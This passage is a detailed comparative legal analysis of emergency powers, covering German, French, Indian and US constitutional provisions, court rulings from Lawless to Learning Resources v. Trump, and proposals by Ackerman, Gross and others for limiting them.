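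The main weakness is that the Joint Committee triggers its own power by finding, with a two-thirds vote, that the Bundestag cannot meet. This is hard to avoid when the capital may be under attack, and the committee's mixed membership makes a false finding less likely.

No government has used these rules, so nobody knows whether the Joint Committee would work. The narrow definition has probably mattered most in practice, because neither the left-wing terrorism of the 1970s nor COVID-19 was an armed attack, and governments had to ask the Bundestag for ordinary legislation. This did not always limit them strictly. In March 2020 the Bundestag declared an epidemic emergency under a statute that let the health minister issue far-reaching orders.

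### Derogation and the courts

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights come from the same United Nations draft. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) describes how judges have applied Article 15.

Both treaties set the threshold at an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the court defined this as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and endangers the organised life of the community. The danger must be actual or imminent, and the restrictions the Convention ordinarily permits must be plainly inadequate. The emergency can be confined to one region and can last for many years.

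Judges separately assess whether a measure was necessary. They ask whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the government kept the measure under review, and what safeguards protected the people it affected. A government must also tell the Council of Europe's secretary general what measures it is taking, why, and when they end.

The Covenant has a longer list than the Convention of rights that governments cannot suspend in an emergency. It adds freedom of thought, conscience and religion, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom from imprisonment for debt. It also forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. But its enforcement is weaker, because the committee that hears complaints under the Covenant cannot issue binding judgments.

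Two detention cases show how the necessity test works. In November 1988 the European court ruled that Britain had broken the Convention by holding terrorism suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. Britain responded by derogating. Police in Northern Ireland then held Peter Brannigan for six and a half days and Patrick McBride for just over four. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the court deferred to the government because it considered national authorities better placed than international judges to assess an emergency. It also noted that detainees could challenge an unlawful arrest through habeas corpus and had a right to see a lawyer after 48 hours.

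In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the court again accepted that there was an emergency, because of the Kurdish insurgency in the south-east. But the police had held Zeki Aksoy for at least 14 days without access to a judge, a lawyer or his family, and the court ruled that the emergency did not require this. They had also tortured him, and states cannot derogate from the ban on torture.

The necessity test decided both cases, since each government had little difficulty showing that an emergency existed. Judges have occasionally found that there was no emergency. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints first, rejected the derogation by the Greek colonels who had seized power in 1967. Greece left the Council of Europe, and the military regime lasted until 1974. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the court ruled that protests after an election in 2008 had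 not threatened the life of the nation. The ruling came 13 years after the authorities had stopped a newspaper from publishing.

International review also depends on national judges. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey dismissed public employees under an emergency decree that left courts free to examine the reasons for the dismissals. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a simplified dismissal procedure could be justified, but found that the Turkish courts had not seriously examined the employee's arguments, which left him with almost no judicial review in practice.

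### Article 16 of the French constitution

France's 1958 constitution, written under Charles de Gaulle, is much closer to Schmitt's view. Article 16 lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require if two conditions are met. There must be a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and the constitutional authorities must be unable to function normally. De Gaulle had in mind the defeat of 1940, when the French state collapsed within weeks.

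The French president must consult the prime minister, the presidents of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council before taking emergency powers, but none of them can stop him. During the emergency, parliament meets automatically and he cannot dissolve the National Assembly. The original text set no time limit and gave parliament no right to cancel his measures, so the president who declared the emergency and held the powers also decided when to give them up.

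On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired generals who opposed de Gaulle's plans for Algerian self-determination led a revolt in Algiers. De Gaulle invoked Article 16 on 23 April, and the Constitutional Council advised that its conditions were met. The revolt collapsed within three days, but de Gaulle kept his powers until 29 September. He created a special military court and allowed police to hold some suspects for 15 days. Several measures remained in force until July 1962.

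The OAS, an armed group opposed to Algerian independence, was still carrying out bombings and assassinations, as de Gaulle's supporters could point out. These attacks were a good reason for stronger police powers, but they did not show that parliament or the government in Paris could not function.

The safeguards in France's 1958 constitution achieved little when de Gaulle invoked Article 16 in 1961. Parliament sat, but de Gaulle maintained that it could not pass laws in the special session that summer, and the Assembly's president refused to admit a motion of censure in September. In *Rubin de Servens* (1962), France's highest administrative court held that it could not review the decision to invoke Article 16 or how long the president kept it in force. It also declined to review measures on subjects that normally require a statute. When France ratified the European Convention on Human Rights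 in 1974, it entered a reservation to protect the president's freedom to act under the article.

A 2008 amendment allows the president of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators to ask the Constitutional Council, after 30 days, whether the conditions still exist. After 60 days the council must examine the question on its own initiative, and it can do so again at any time after that. Under this rule, opponents in 1961 could have requested a review by late May, four months before de Gaulle gave up his powers. But the council issues only a public opinion, which the article does not require the president to follow. No president has tested the new rule, because later governments have preferred the statutory state of emergency, as they did from 2015 to 2017.

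### India under Indira Gandhi

India's constitution of 1950 gave parliament and the courts formal roles in an emergency. Article 352 let the president, on ministers' advice, declare an emergency over war, external aggression or "internal disturbance". Both houses of parliament had to approve it within two months, but it could then continue indefinitely. India declared an emergency during its war with Pakistan in December 1971, and it was still in force in 1975.

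On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had misused government resources in her 1971 election campaign. It annulled her election and barred her from office for six years. On 24 June a Supreme Court judge let her remain prime minister during her appeal, but without a vote in parliament. The next day the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan told a large rally in Delhi that police should refuse immoral orders. At Gandhi's request, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed declared an emergency just before midnight. Her cabinet learned of it the next morning, after the government had cut the electricity to major newspapers and begun to arrest opponents.

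Gandhi argued that strikes and protests were paralysing the country and that Narayan had incited the security forces to mutiny. There had been serious disorder, including a national railway strike and the assassination of a minister. But the strike had ended a year earlier, and the most urgent new problem in June 1975 was the threat to her own position. By the end of the emergency, the authorities had arrested 110,806 people, including some ordinary criminals, under two security laws. They also censored the press and ran a sterilisation campaign that was often coercive.

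Parliament approved the emergency easily, as Rossiter's remark about disciplined majorities would suggest. It then protected the emergency with the 38th Amendment to the constitution, which barred courts from reviewing an emergency declaration. The 39th Amendment, passed while Gandhi's appeal was pending, put disputes over a prime minister's election beyond the courts. In November 1975 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the 39th Amendment that protected her 1971 election, but it also overturned the judgment against her.

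### The habeas corpus case

A writ of habeas corpus orders the authorities to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. On 27 June 1975, India's president suspended the right to ask any court to enforce several constitutional rights, including Article 21, which forbids the state to take a person's life or liberty except by a procedure established by law. Nine regional high courts held that detainees could still seek this writ by arguing that an arrest broke the detention law itself or was made in bad faith.

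India's Supreme Court overruled several High Courts on 28 April 1976, by four votes to one, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*. The majority held that detainees could rely only on Article 21 of the constitution for their right to liberty, so nobody could challenge a detention while the article's enforcement was suspended. The government's lawyer accepted that, on this reasoning, if a policeman killed someone out of spite, the victim's family would have no remedy.

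Justice H. R. Khanna dissented. He argued that the state had no power to take life or liberty without legal authority even before the constitution existed, and that suspending Article 21 could not create such a power. The majority had some support in the constitution's text, which allowed the president to bar people from bringing claims under that article to court. But the high courts had found a reasonable way to respect the text and still review whether officials had obeyed the detention law. In January 1977 the government passed over Khanna, who was next in seniority, for chief justice. The Supreme Court formally overruled the decision in 2017.

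### The election and the 44th Amendment

Gandhi called an election in January 1977, lost her majority and her own seat in March, and ended the emergency on 21 March. The law did not require her to hold the vote then, since parliament had twice used the emergency to extend its term. Her reasons are still disputed, but a common explanation is that she expected to win, perhaps partly because censorship had hidden the public's anger from her. Voters could remove her because officials still counted the ballots honestly and she accepted the result.

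The new government's 44th Amendment, which took effect in 1979, rewrote the rules.

| | In June 1975 | After the 44th Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic ground | Internal disturbance | Armed rebellion |
| Advice to the president | No written cabinet decision needed | Cabinet decision in writing |
| Approval by both houses | Within two months, by simple majority | Within one month, by two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members |
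| Duration once approved | No limit | Six months, renewable by the same vote |
| Early end | President revokes | President must also revoke if the lower house votes for it |
| Rights beyond suspension | None | Article 21 and protections in criminal cases |

One tenth of the lower house's members can now also demand a special sitting to consider ending an emergency. The amendment removed the bar on court review too, as the Israel Democracy Institute notes in *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*.

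Only some of these changes would have made a difference in 1975. Gandhi's party had won 352 of the 518 seats in the lower house, just over two thirds, so it could have met the new voting requirement there without allies. The cabinet approved the emergency the next morning, so it would probably have signed a letter the night before. The narrower ground and the protection of Article 21 would have been more serious obstacles. Street protests were not an armed rebellion, and the Supreme Court could not have cited the suspension of Article 21 to turn detainees away.

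India has not declared a national emergency since 1977. The limits and the memory of Indira Gandhi's defeat may have helped, but governments also have other powers they can use instead. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Narendra Modi's government has used emergency powers in opposition-run states, governed extensively through presidential orders and passed harsh counterterrorism laws. Preventive detention does not require an emergency either. The 44th Amendment included stricter limits on it, but no government has brought that part into force.

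## National emergencies in the United States, 1861 to 2026

The American constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, as Goitein points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. It has no equivalent of Article 48 of the Weimar constitution or Article 16 of the French one. Its main emergency provision allows the government to suspend habeas corpus when "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require ...". The clause does not specify who may do so, and Abraham Lincoln claimed the power for himself in 1861. Modern presidents rely mostly on powers that Congress has given them by ordinary statute and now finds very hard to take back.

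### Lincoln, Merryman and Milligan

The Civil War began in April 1861 while Congress was out of session. A mob in Baltimore attacked soldiers on their way to defend Washington, and Marylanders burned railway bridges to keep more from coming. On 27 April Lincoln authorised his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and Washington.

A month later soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer accused of destroying bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general holding Merryman to bring him to court. The general refused, citing Lincoln's order. Taney then sent a marshal to arrest the general for contempt, but guards turned the marshal away. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ, because the clause is in the article on Congress's powers. Lincoln did not comply.

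Lincoln answered in a message to Congress in July. He argued that the framers could not have meant a danger to run its course until Congress met, and he asked whether the government should let all the other laws fail in order to keep this one. Taney had the better reading of the text. Lincoln's argument from necessity is persuasive for the first weeks, when rebels might have cut off the capital. But he was partly responsible for Congress's absence, because he had set its session for 4 July, eleven weeks after he summoned it. Congress authorised him to suspend the writ in March 1863.

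The Supreme Court did not rule on Lincoln's methods until 1866, a year after the war ended. In 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an opponent of the war in Indiana, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring to free Confederate prisoners and start a revolt. In *Ex parte Milligan*, all nine justices held that the commission had no authority to try him, and five added that even Congress could not have granted that authority while Indiana's ordinary courts were open. The ruling freed Milligan. Justice David Davis admitted that wartime passions had prevented calm discussion of such questions.

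### Youngstown and the three categories

The Court acted much faster in 1952. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He named no statute authorizing the seizure and relied on the inherent powers of his office. The Cato Institute notes that he had reason to expect the Court to defer to him, because Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices and American forces had suffered more than 100,000 casualties. Less than two months after the seizure, the Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

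Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than the Court's. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them.

| What Congress has done | The president's power |
|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest: his own powers plus those Congress gave him |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" in which circumstances matter |
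| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | At its lowest: only what the constitution gives him and Congress cannot take away |

Jackson placed the seizure in the lowest category. When Congress wrote a major labour law in 1947, it considered letting the government seize plants but chose other procedures for dealing with strikes.

Jackson had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, and he used Article 48 as a warning. He wrote that it had tempted every German government, whatever its politics. He thought the framers of the US Constitution had left out a general emergency power partly because they suspected such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

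Jackson's categories protect Congress well against a president who acts without a statute, but they offer little protection if Congress has already passed a vague one, because a president who can point to a statute is in the category where presidential power is strongest. Jackson saw this danger and wrote that only Congress could keep power from slipping through its fingers.

### The National Emergencies Act and its veto

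In 1973 a special Senate committee reported that the country had been in a declared emergency for forty years. President Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of March 1933, Harry Truman one over the Korean War in 1950, and Richard Nixon two more, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. All four were still in force, and no rule required anyone to end them. They gave the president powers under about 470 provisions of federal law.

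Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended powers based on existing emergencies two years later. Under the act, a president who declares a new emergency must name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it by publishing a notice and telling Congress. Each house is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

The most important safeguard was a legislative veto, which allowed a simple majority in each house to end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. The Reichstag had a similar power under Article 48, but Hindenburg could escape it by dissolving the legislature, which an American president could not do.

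The Supreme Court removed this safeguard in a case about immigration. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. The House of Representatives then canceled that decision using a legislative veto in immigration law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two, holding that Congress is legislating when it changes someone's legal rights or duties, so both houses must pass the measure and the president must have the chance to veto it.

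Chadha's case involved a veto by one house of Congress and the National Emergencies Act required a vote of both, but each procedure bypassed the president. Justice Byron White objected that Congress had put legislative vetoes into nearly 200 statutes as a condition of delegating power. He thought that without them Congress would have to refuse to delegate necessary powers or lose control of the people who received them. In 1985 Congress changed the emergencies act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, criticises this kind of repair in *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (Yale Journal on Regulation) because Congress removed the vetoes from the affected statutes without taking back the powers they were meant to control.

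### The border-wall votes of 2019

Neither house voted on ending an emergency until 2019. That February, President Donald Trump declared an emergency to use military construction funds for a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for it. He said, "I didn't need to do this", and explained that he wanted to build faster. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions.

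| Vote in 2019 | For ending it | Against | Simple majority | Two thirds | Short of two thirds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 26 February | 245 | 182 | 214 | 285 | 40 |
| Senate, 14 March | 59 | 41 | 51 | 67 | 8 |
| House, 26 March (override) | 248 | 181 | 215 | 286 | 38 |
| Senate, 25 September | 54 | 41 | 48 | 64 | 10 |
| House, 27 September | 236 | 174 | 206 | 274 | 38 |
| Senate, 17 October (override) | 53 | 36 | 45 | 60 | 7 |

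Every vote produced a majority for ending the emergency but fell short of two thirds. Under the original 1976 procedure, the emergency would have ended with the Senate's vote on 14 March, after 27 days. It lasted until President Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office in January 2021. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency in force, provided the president wants it to continue.

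The figures may slightly overstate the opposition, since a senator who expects a veto can vote against the president without changing the outcome. Congress can also end an emergency without a two-thirds majority if the president signs the resolution. In 2023 Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which the House had passed by only 229 votes to 197, but he was already planning to end that emergency within weeks.

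A president's party can also prevent the vote. The act sets deadlines for each house to consider a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count towards the deadline for considering resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs.

### Emergencies as a way to make policy

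According to Chachko, about 150 statutory provisions now give the executive emergency authority. Goitein counts 137 that a president can use after declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, including powers to take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transport. Older, separate emergency laws grant further powers. The Insurrection Act, for example, allows a president to use the army against civil unrest without declaring an emergency.

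The number of emergencies in force rose from 30 in 2013 to 54 when Chachko wrote in 2026. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, counted 51 that November. The oldest one still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Most of the others also support sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president block transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

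Presidents stretched that phrase long before Trump. The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* gives the example of Barack Obama, who declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015. A senior member of his staff then said the United States did not believe Venezuela posed a threat to its national security. Long-running sanctions may be sensible policy, but Congress has had decades to write an ordinary law for them.

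More recently, presidents have used emergency powers for domestic matters. Sixteen declarations in the last fifteen years were about domestic or mixed subjects such as immigration, supply chains and policing, and thirteen of those came in the last five years. Biden also tried to use an emergency statute to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2023.

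Trump has gone much further in his second term. He declared nine national emergencies in his first eight months, compared with eleven in Biden's four years. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) compares the emergency orders that presidents have issued outside IEEPA. In one year Trump issued roughly as many as any of his predecessors had in four or eight years, and at that pace he would exceed all the administrations since 2000 combined. The comparison counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", so it leaves out agency actions and most troop deployments. It may also include some orders that mention an emergency without using special powers. These errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

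On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the declaration, he called the country's energy supply inadequate and warned that new technology would increase demand. Three days later, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States would need to double its energy supply for AI. Agencies have since used the emergency to keep coal plants open, shorten environmental reviews and challenge state environmental laws. Trump extended the emergency for another year in January 2026.

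Data centres need a lot of electricity, and new power stations and lines take years to approve, but the administration's treatment of wind power is hard to reconcile with a shortage. Diamond reports that the administration's opposition to renewable energy helped cause the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity, enough for almost ten million homes. A government that urgently needed electricity would presumably want it from every source. Demand also grew gradually and as widely forecast, so Congress had time to change the permit laws if it thought approvals took too long.

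### What the Supreme Court has limited

On 1 February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to announce tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. No president had used the act for tariffs before. In April he declared a second emergency, over trade deficits, and put a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country. He changed the rates often, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent within days of the April announcement.

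In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against President Trump by six votes to three on 20 February 2026. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, but the government relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets presidents regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

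The government reasonably countered that IEEPA allows a president to prohibit imports altogether, and that a tariff looks like a milder version of the same power. The majority answered that tariffs differ in kind from the act's other powers because they raise revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that the ordinary meaning of "regulate" includes tariffs. He added that an appeals court had read the same words that way in 1975, when it upheld Nixon's import duties, and that Congress would have known this when it passed IEEPA two years later.

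The justices in the majority also disagreed about their reasoning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. Roberts and two other justices applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of great economic or political importance. Roberts wrote that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes too. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. Because Roberts lacked a majority on this point, it is uncertain how strictly the Court will read the next emergency statute.

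The tariffs stayed in force during the litigation because the lower courts suspended their own rulings. Customs officials estimated that the government would have to refund about $166 billion. Refunds go to the companies that paid the duties, and their customers and competitors may never recover what they lost.

The Court had limited emergency troop deployments two months earlier, in *Trump v. Illinois*. In October 2025 Trump had ordered 300 National Guard members to Chicago, where people were protesting against immigration arrests. A statute lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. The administration took "regular forces" to mean federal civilian officers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025), the Court thought the phrase "likely refers to the regular forces of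 the United States military". On that reading, the statute probably applies only where a president could lawfully use the military to enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids that, and the government had identified no exception, so the Court voted six to three to leave in place an order that had blocked the deployment since 9 October.

Both rulings are narrow. *Trump v. Illinois* was a preliminary order, and Just Security reports that Trump could still invoke the Insurrection Act or claim inherent authority, though the Court's reasoning makes both harder. *Learning Resources* left intact IEEPA's sanctions powers and the statutes that do mention tariffs, and it did not end the emergencies. After the ruling, Trump dropped the tariffs he had threatened under IEEPA against countries that supplied oil to Cuba, but kept the Cuban emergency in force, according to the Leadership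 Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

The Supreme Court has ruled against both Biden and Trump on emergency powers without deciding whether an emergency existed, which Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, identifies as the largest gap in judicial review. Judges often treat that as a political question. Diamond counts nearly 100 statutory powers that require only a declaration of emergency. Trump has used the energy emergency to activate one of them, which lifts the Defense Production Act's limits on directing investment in domestic industry. A close reading of the statute will not restrain him there, because the declaration is its only condition.

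Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University who helped bring the tariff case, wants judges to examine the facts behind a declaration. The usual objection, that presidents have better information and more expertise, is a good reason for caution about a secret military threat but not for accepting a claim that public evidence contradicts. In Oregon, a judge whom Trump had appointed blocked a similar Guard deployment after finding Trump's assessment of the danger "simply untethered to the facts".

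### Chachko's rule of interpretation

Chachko proposes a rule she calls authority-matching. When a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, a court should ask whether a narrower statute normally governs the subject. If one does, the court should presume that Congress did not mean the emergency statute to override it. Several laws already deal with tariffs and set procedures, caps or time limits, so under this rule a president should have to use those laws rather than avoid their limits by declaring an emergency.

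She prefers this to the major questions doctrine because almost any response to a real crisis is economically or politically important. Congress also writes emergency statutes vaguely on purpose because it cannot foresee the details, so requiring clear permission could make those statutes unusable when the country needs them. Her rule leaves the president free to act where Congress has not legislated.

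Chachko's rule can run into difficulty when a narrower law exists but is too slow. A tariff statute that requires months of investigation would help little in a sudden trade war, and Congress may have passed the emergency statute for just such a situation. The rule is only a presumption, so judges have some room to recognise these cases. It helps less with powers that Congress expressly attached to an emergency declaration, such as the investment waiver, because the specific law itself contains the emergency exception.

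### Automatic expiry and the objections

Most reform proposals would make emergencies expire unless Congress votes to continue them. In *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*, Somin (2026) quotes a version that would end each declaration after 30 days unless Congress approved it for a year, with further votes every year. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (November 2026), Somin and Joshua Braver of the University of Wisconsin propose a shorter limit of 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin would also limit actions under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days without Congress's approval, forbid such actions against democratic allies, and tighten the rules on using troops at home.

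Automatic expiry avoids the problem in *Chadha* because Congress does not have to pass anything to end an emergency. It would have to pass a law to continue one, which the president would willingly sign. In 2019 the wall emergency would have needed a majority in both houses to continue, so the House, which voted 245 to 182 against it, could have ended it alone by refusing to renew it. The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority for each successive renewal.

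The simplest objection is that Congress might be unable to meet, or might let a necessary power lapse through delay or bargaining over other issues. In the Senate, where 41 members can usually block a bill, a minority could end powers still needed in a real emergency. A fast procedure with a guaranteed vote would solve that problem, and reform bills commonly include one. If an attack stopped Congress from meeting, a 10-day limit might be dangerous, so a bill should provide for that case.

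Sanctions are harder to fit into a system that requires Congress to vote on renewing each emergency. With about 50 emergencies in force, most of them under IEEPA, Congress would have to hold dozens of votes a year, and a missed vote could release a hostile government's frozen money. Senator Mike Lee's original 2019 bill exempted emergencies that rested only on IEEPA. The exemption would have made the workload manageable but left most declared emergencies under the existing rules. It would be better to move long-standing sanctions into ordinary statutes and reserve emergency powers for new threats.

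Rossiter's worry about disciplined majorities also applies. But even loyal members would have to vote publicly for each emergency, whereas now they can support one by doing nothing.

Reform has had support from both parties. In *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Canaparo and Larkin (2023) accuse presidents of both parties of using emergency powers for political agendas. In 2024, committees in both houses voted by large margins for bills to make emergencies expire automatically, but none became law. Frazier (2026) gives a further reason for urgency in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warning that fear of AI catastrophes could get officials used to invoking such powers before any emergency occurs.

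The main obstacle is again the veto. A president can veto a bill that limits his emergency powers, and Congress would then need the same two-thirds majorities it failed to reach in 2019. Diamond thinks this all but rules out legislation while Trump is in office. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) is less pessimistic and argues from history that Congress can reclaim powers it has delegated. The National Emergencies Act became law because Gerald Ford, who had taken office after Nixon resigned over Watergate, signed limits on his own powers. A president might be more willing to sign a bill that took effect only under his successor, since it would not limit his own powers.

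## Can law bind a government in an emergency? The debate since 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States arrested hundreds of foreigners, planned military trials and widened surveillance. Legal scholars returned to Schmitt's question of whether rules made in calm times can control a government in a crisis. Most accept that frightened governments will sometimes do things that ordinary law forbids. They disagree about whether the law can limit this, and about whether legislators, judges or voters should enforce any limit.

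### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, trusts legislators. He argues that terrorism fits neither the law of war nor the law of crime. A war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty, but nobody can say when a terrorist network has gone. Criminal law works well against most conspiracies, but just after a massacre it does not meet the public's need to see the state acting to prevent a second attack. Terrorists can kill many people but cannot replace the government, so the main danger to the constitution is that politicians will respond to a few weeks of panic with permanent restrictions.

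Under his plan, the executive could declare an emergency only after an actual large attack, and could then detain suspects without the usual evidence. A threat would not be enough, because security services report serious threats every day and mark the reports secret. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. After that, the emergency would end unless the legislature renewed it about every two months, by a larger majority each time.

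In a legislature of 300 in which everyone votes, the numbers would be as follows.

| Majority required | Period it covers | Votes to continue | Votes that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | First two months | 151 | 150 |
| 60 percent | Months 3 and 4 | 180 | 121 |
| 70 percent | Months 5 and 6 | 210 | 91 |
| 80 percent | Every two months after that | 240 | 61 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, half the members must object to end the emergency at the first vote, but about a fifth can end it after six months. He expects few legislatures to keep support above 80 percent for long unless the attacks continue. Cautious members who have supported the emergency twice can also oppose it the third time without looking weak. A government that will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use its powers mildly. It also has a reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give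 opposition parties the chair and a majority on the oversight committees, with access to every document.

South Africa's 1996 constitution has a simpler version. A bare majority can first extend an emergency for up to three months, and each later extension needs 60 percent. But the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, 26 more than it needed to keep renewing an emergency without other parties' votes. Under a 70 percent rule, it would have needed 280 votes, and so some support from other parties.

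Indira Gandhi's party, with 352 of 518 seats, would also have fallen 11 votes short of 70 percent. But her government was arresting opposition politicians, and if the rule had counted only votes cast, each arrest of an opposition member would have made the target easier to reach. The percentages should therefore apply to all members, including those in prison.

Ackerman's prediction that support will fall can be tested. He cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union on which 115 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives took its side on 80 percent of the issues in 2001 and 2002. Only 88 votes would be needed to block a renewal at the highest stage, which requires 80 percent approval. Votes on the Patriot Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers after the attacks, are less clear evidence. The House passed it in October 2001 by 357 votes to 66, or 84 percent.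 In December 2005 the House voted to renew parts of it by only 251 to 174, or 59 percent, but the Senate approved the renewal three months later by 89 to 10. A surveillance law is not a declared emergency, but the Senate vote suggests that an 80 percent majority can last for years.

An obvious objection is that 61 members could end a state of emergency the country still needs, perhaps to win a concession on something else. Ackerman replies that a country can slow the rise in the required majority or lower its top figure, and that almost any version would be better than none. He designed the plan for terrorism and leaves open whether it would suit a war.

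Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects to the detention power itself. Ackerman accepts that dragnets will sweep up many innocent people, and for about the first two months he would not let them challenge the evidence before a judge. He would compensate them from the security services' budget, to discourage careless arrests. This would at least improve on the treatment of Japanese Americans interned in the Second World War, whose survivors waited until 1988 for Congress to award them $20,000 each. Ackerman calculates that, after allowing for interest, this came to $3.36 a day for someone held for two years. Cole argues that locking people up without individual grounds for suspicion is wrong even if legislators vote for it. He is also right that most voters would not be the ones detained. Ackerman concedes that rising majorities might do little for Arab Americans, who had few representatives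 to bargain for them. But a country could adopt Ackerman's voting rule without his detention power.

Ackerman gives judges a smaller role, which is to enforce the required vote counts. He would not have them review the first declaration, because the country could not wait for a careful judgment. But if a president kept his powers after a vote of 75 to 25 when the law required 80, a court could rule against him without complicated reasoning.

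### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, then at the University of Minnesota, doubts that emergency law ever stays within its limits. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that a government that promises to follow ordinary law in every crisis will break it and pretend otherwise. If judges instead stretch the law to fit the crisis, their interpretation remains as a precedent. He would keep the law strict and let officials break it in extreme cases, provided they say so publicly. The public would then decide whether to punish or forgive them.

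Gross illustrates this with a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a shopping centre. The law would still ban torture without exception. An investigator who tortured the suspect anyway would have to admit it and risk prison, without knowing in advance whether a prosecutor, a jury or the legislature would show mercy. He relies on that uncertainty to keep such acts rare.

The idea goes back to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who described a ruler's prerogative as "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". Locke thought the people silently consented to this power in advance, and that their only remedy if a ruler abused it was revolt. Gross thinks this trusts rulers too much, and he requires open approval of each act afterwards.

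His best example is Captain George Little, an American naval officer who seized a Danish ship during hostilities with France around 1800. Congress had authorised seizing ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's order also covered ships coming from them, as this one was. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the order could not make the seizure legal and that Little owed damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. The limit on the president's power remained in force, and Little, who had acted in good faith, was not left to pay the damages himself.

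Britain's acts of indemnity did something similar on a larger scale, by protecting officials from lawsuits over illegal acts during wars and rebellions. They also show that the legislature that forgives officials may not represent the people they harmed. In October 1865 Governor Edward Eyre put down a rebellion in Jamaica under martial law, and his forces killed more than 400 people and flogged about 600. The colony's legislature, which represented mainly planters, passed an act of indemnity. When a man who had been flogged sued Eyre in England, the court rejected the claim because of that act.

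Ackerman fears that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue will stir up more panic so that they can keep breaking it. A more ordinary problem is that officials rarely admit to breaking the law. Gross presents Thomas Jefferson as a model because Jefferson believed that the constitution did not allow him to buy Louisiana in 1803 and asked Congress to approve the purchase anyway. But Jefferson admitted that belief in a private letter. After 2001, the American government had its lawyers write opinions that waterboarding was not torture, and in 2009 a new administration declined to prosecute interrogators who had relied on such advice.

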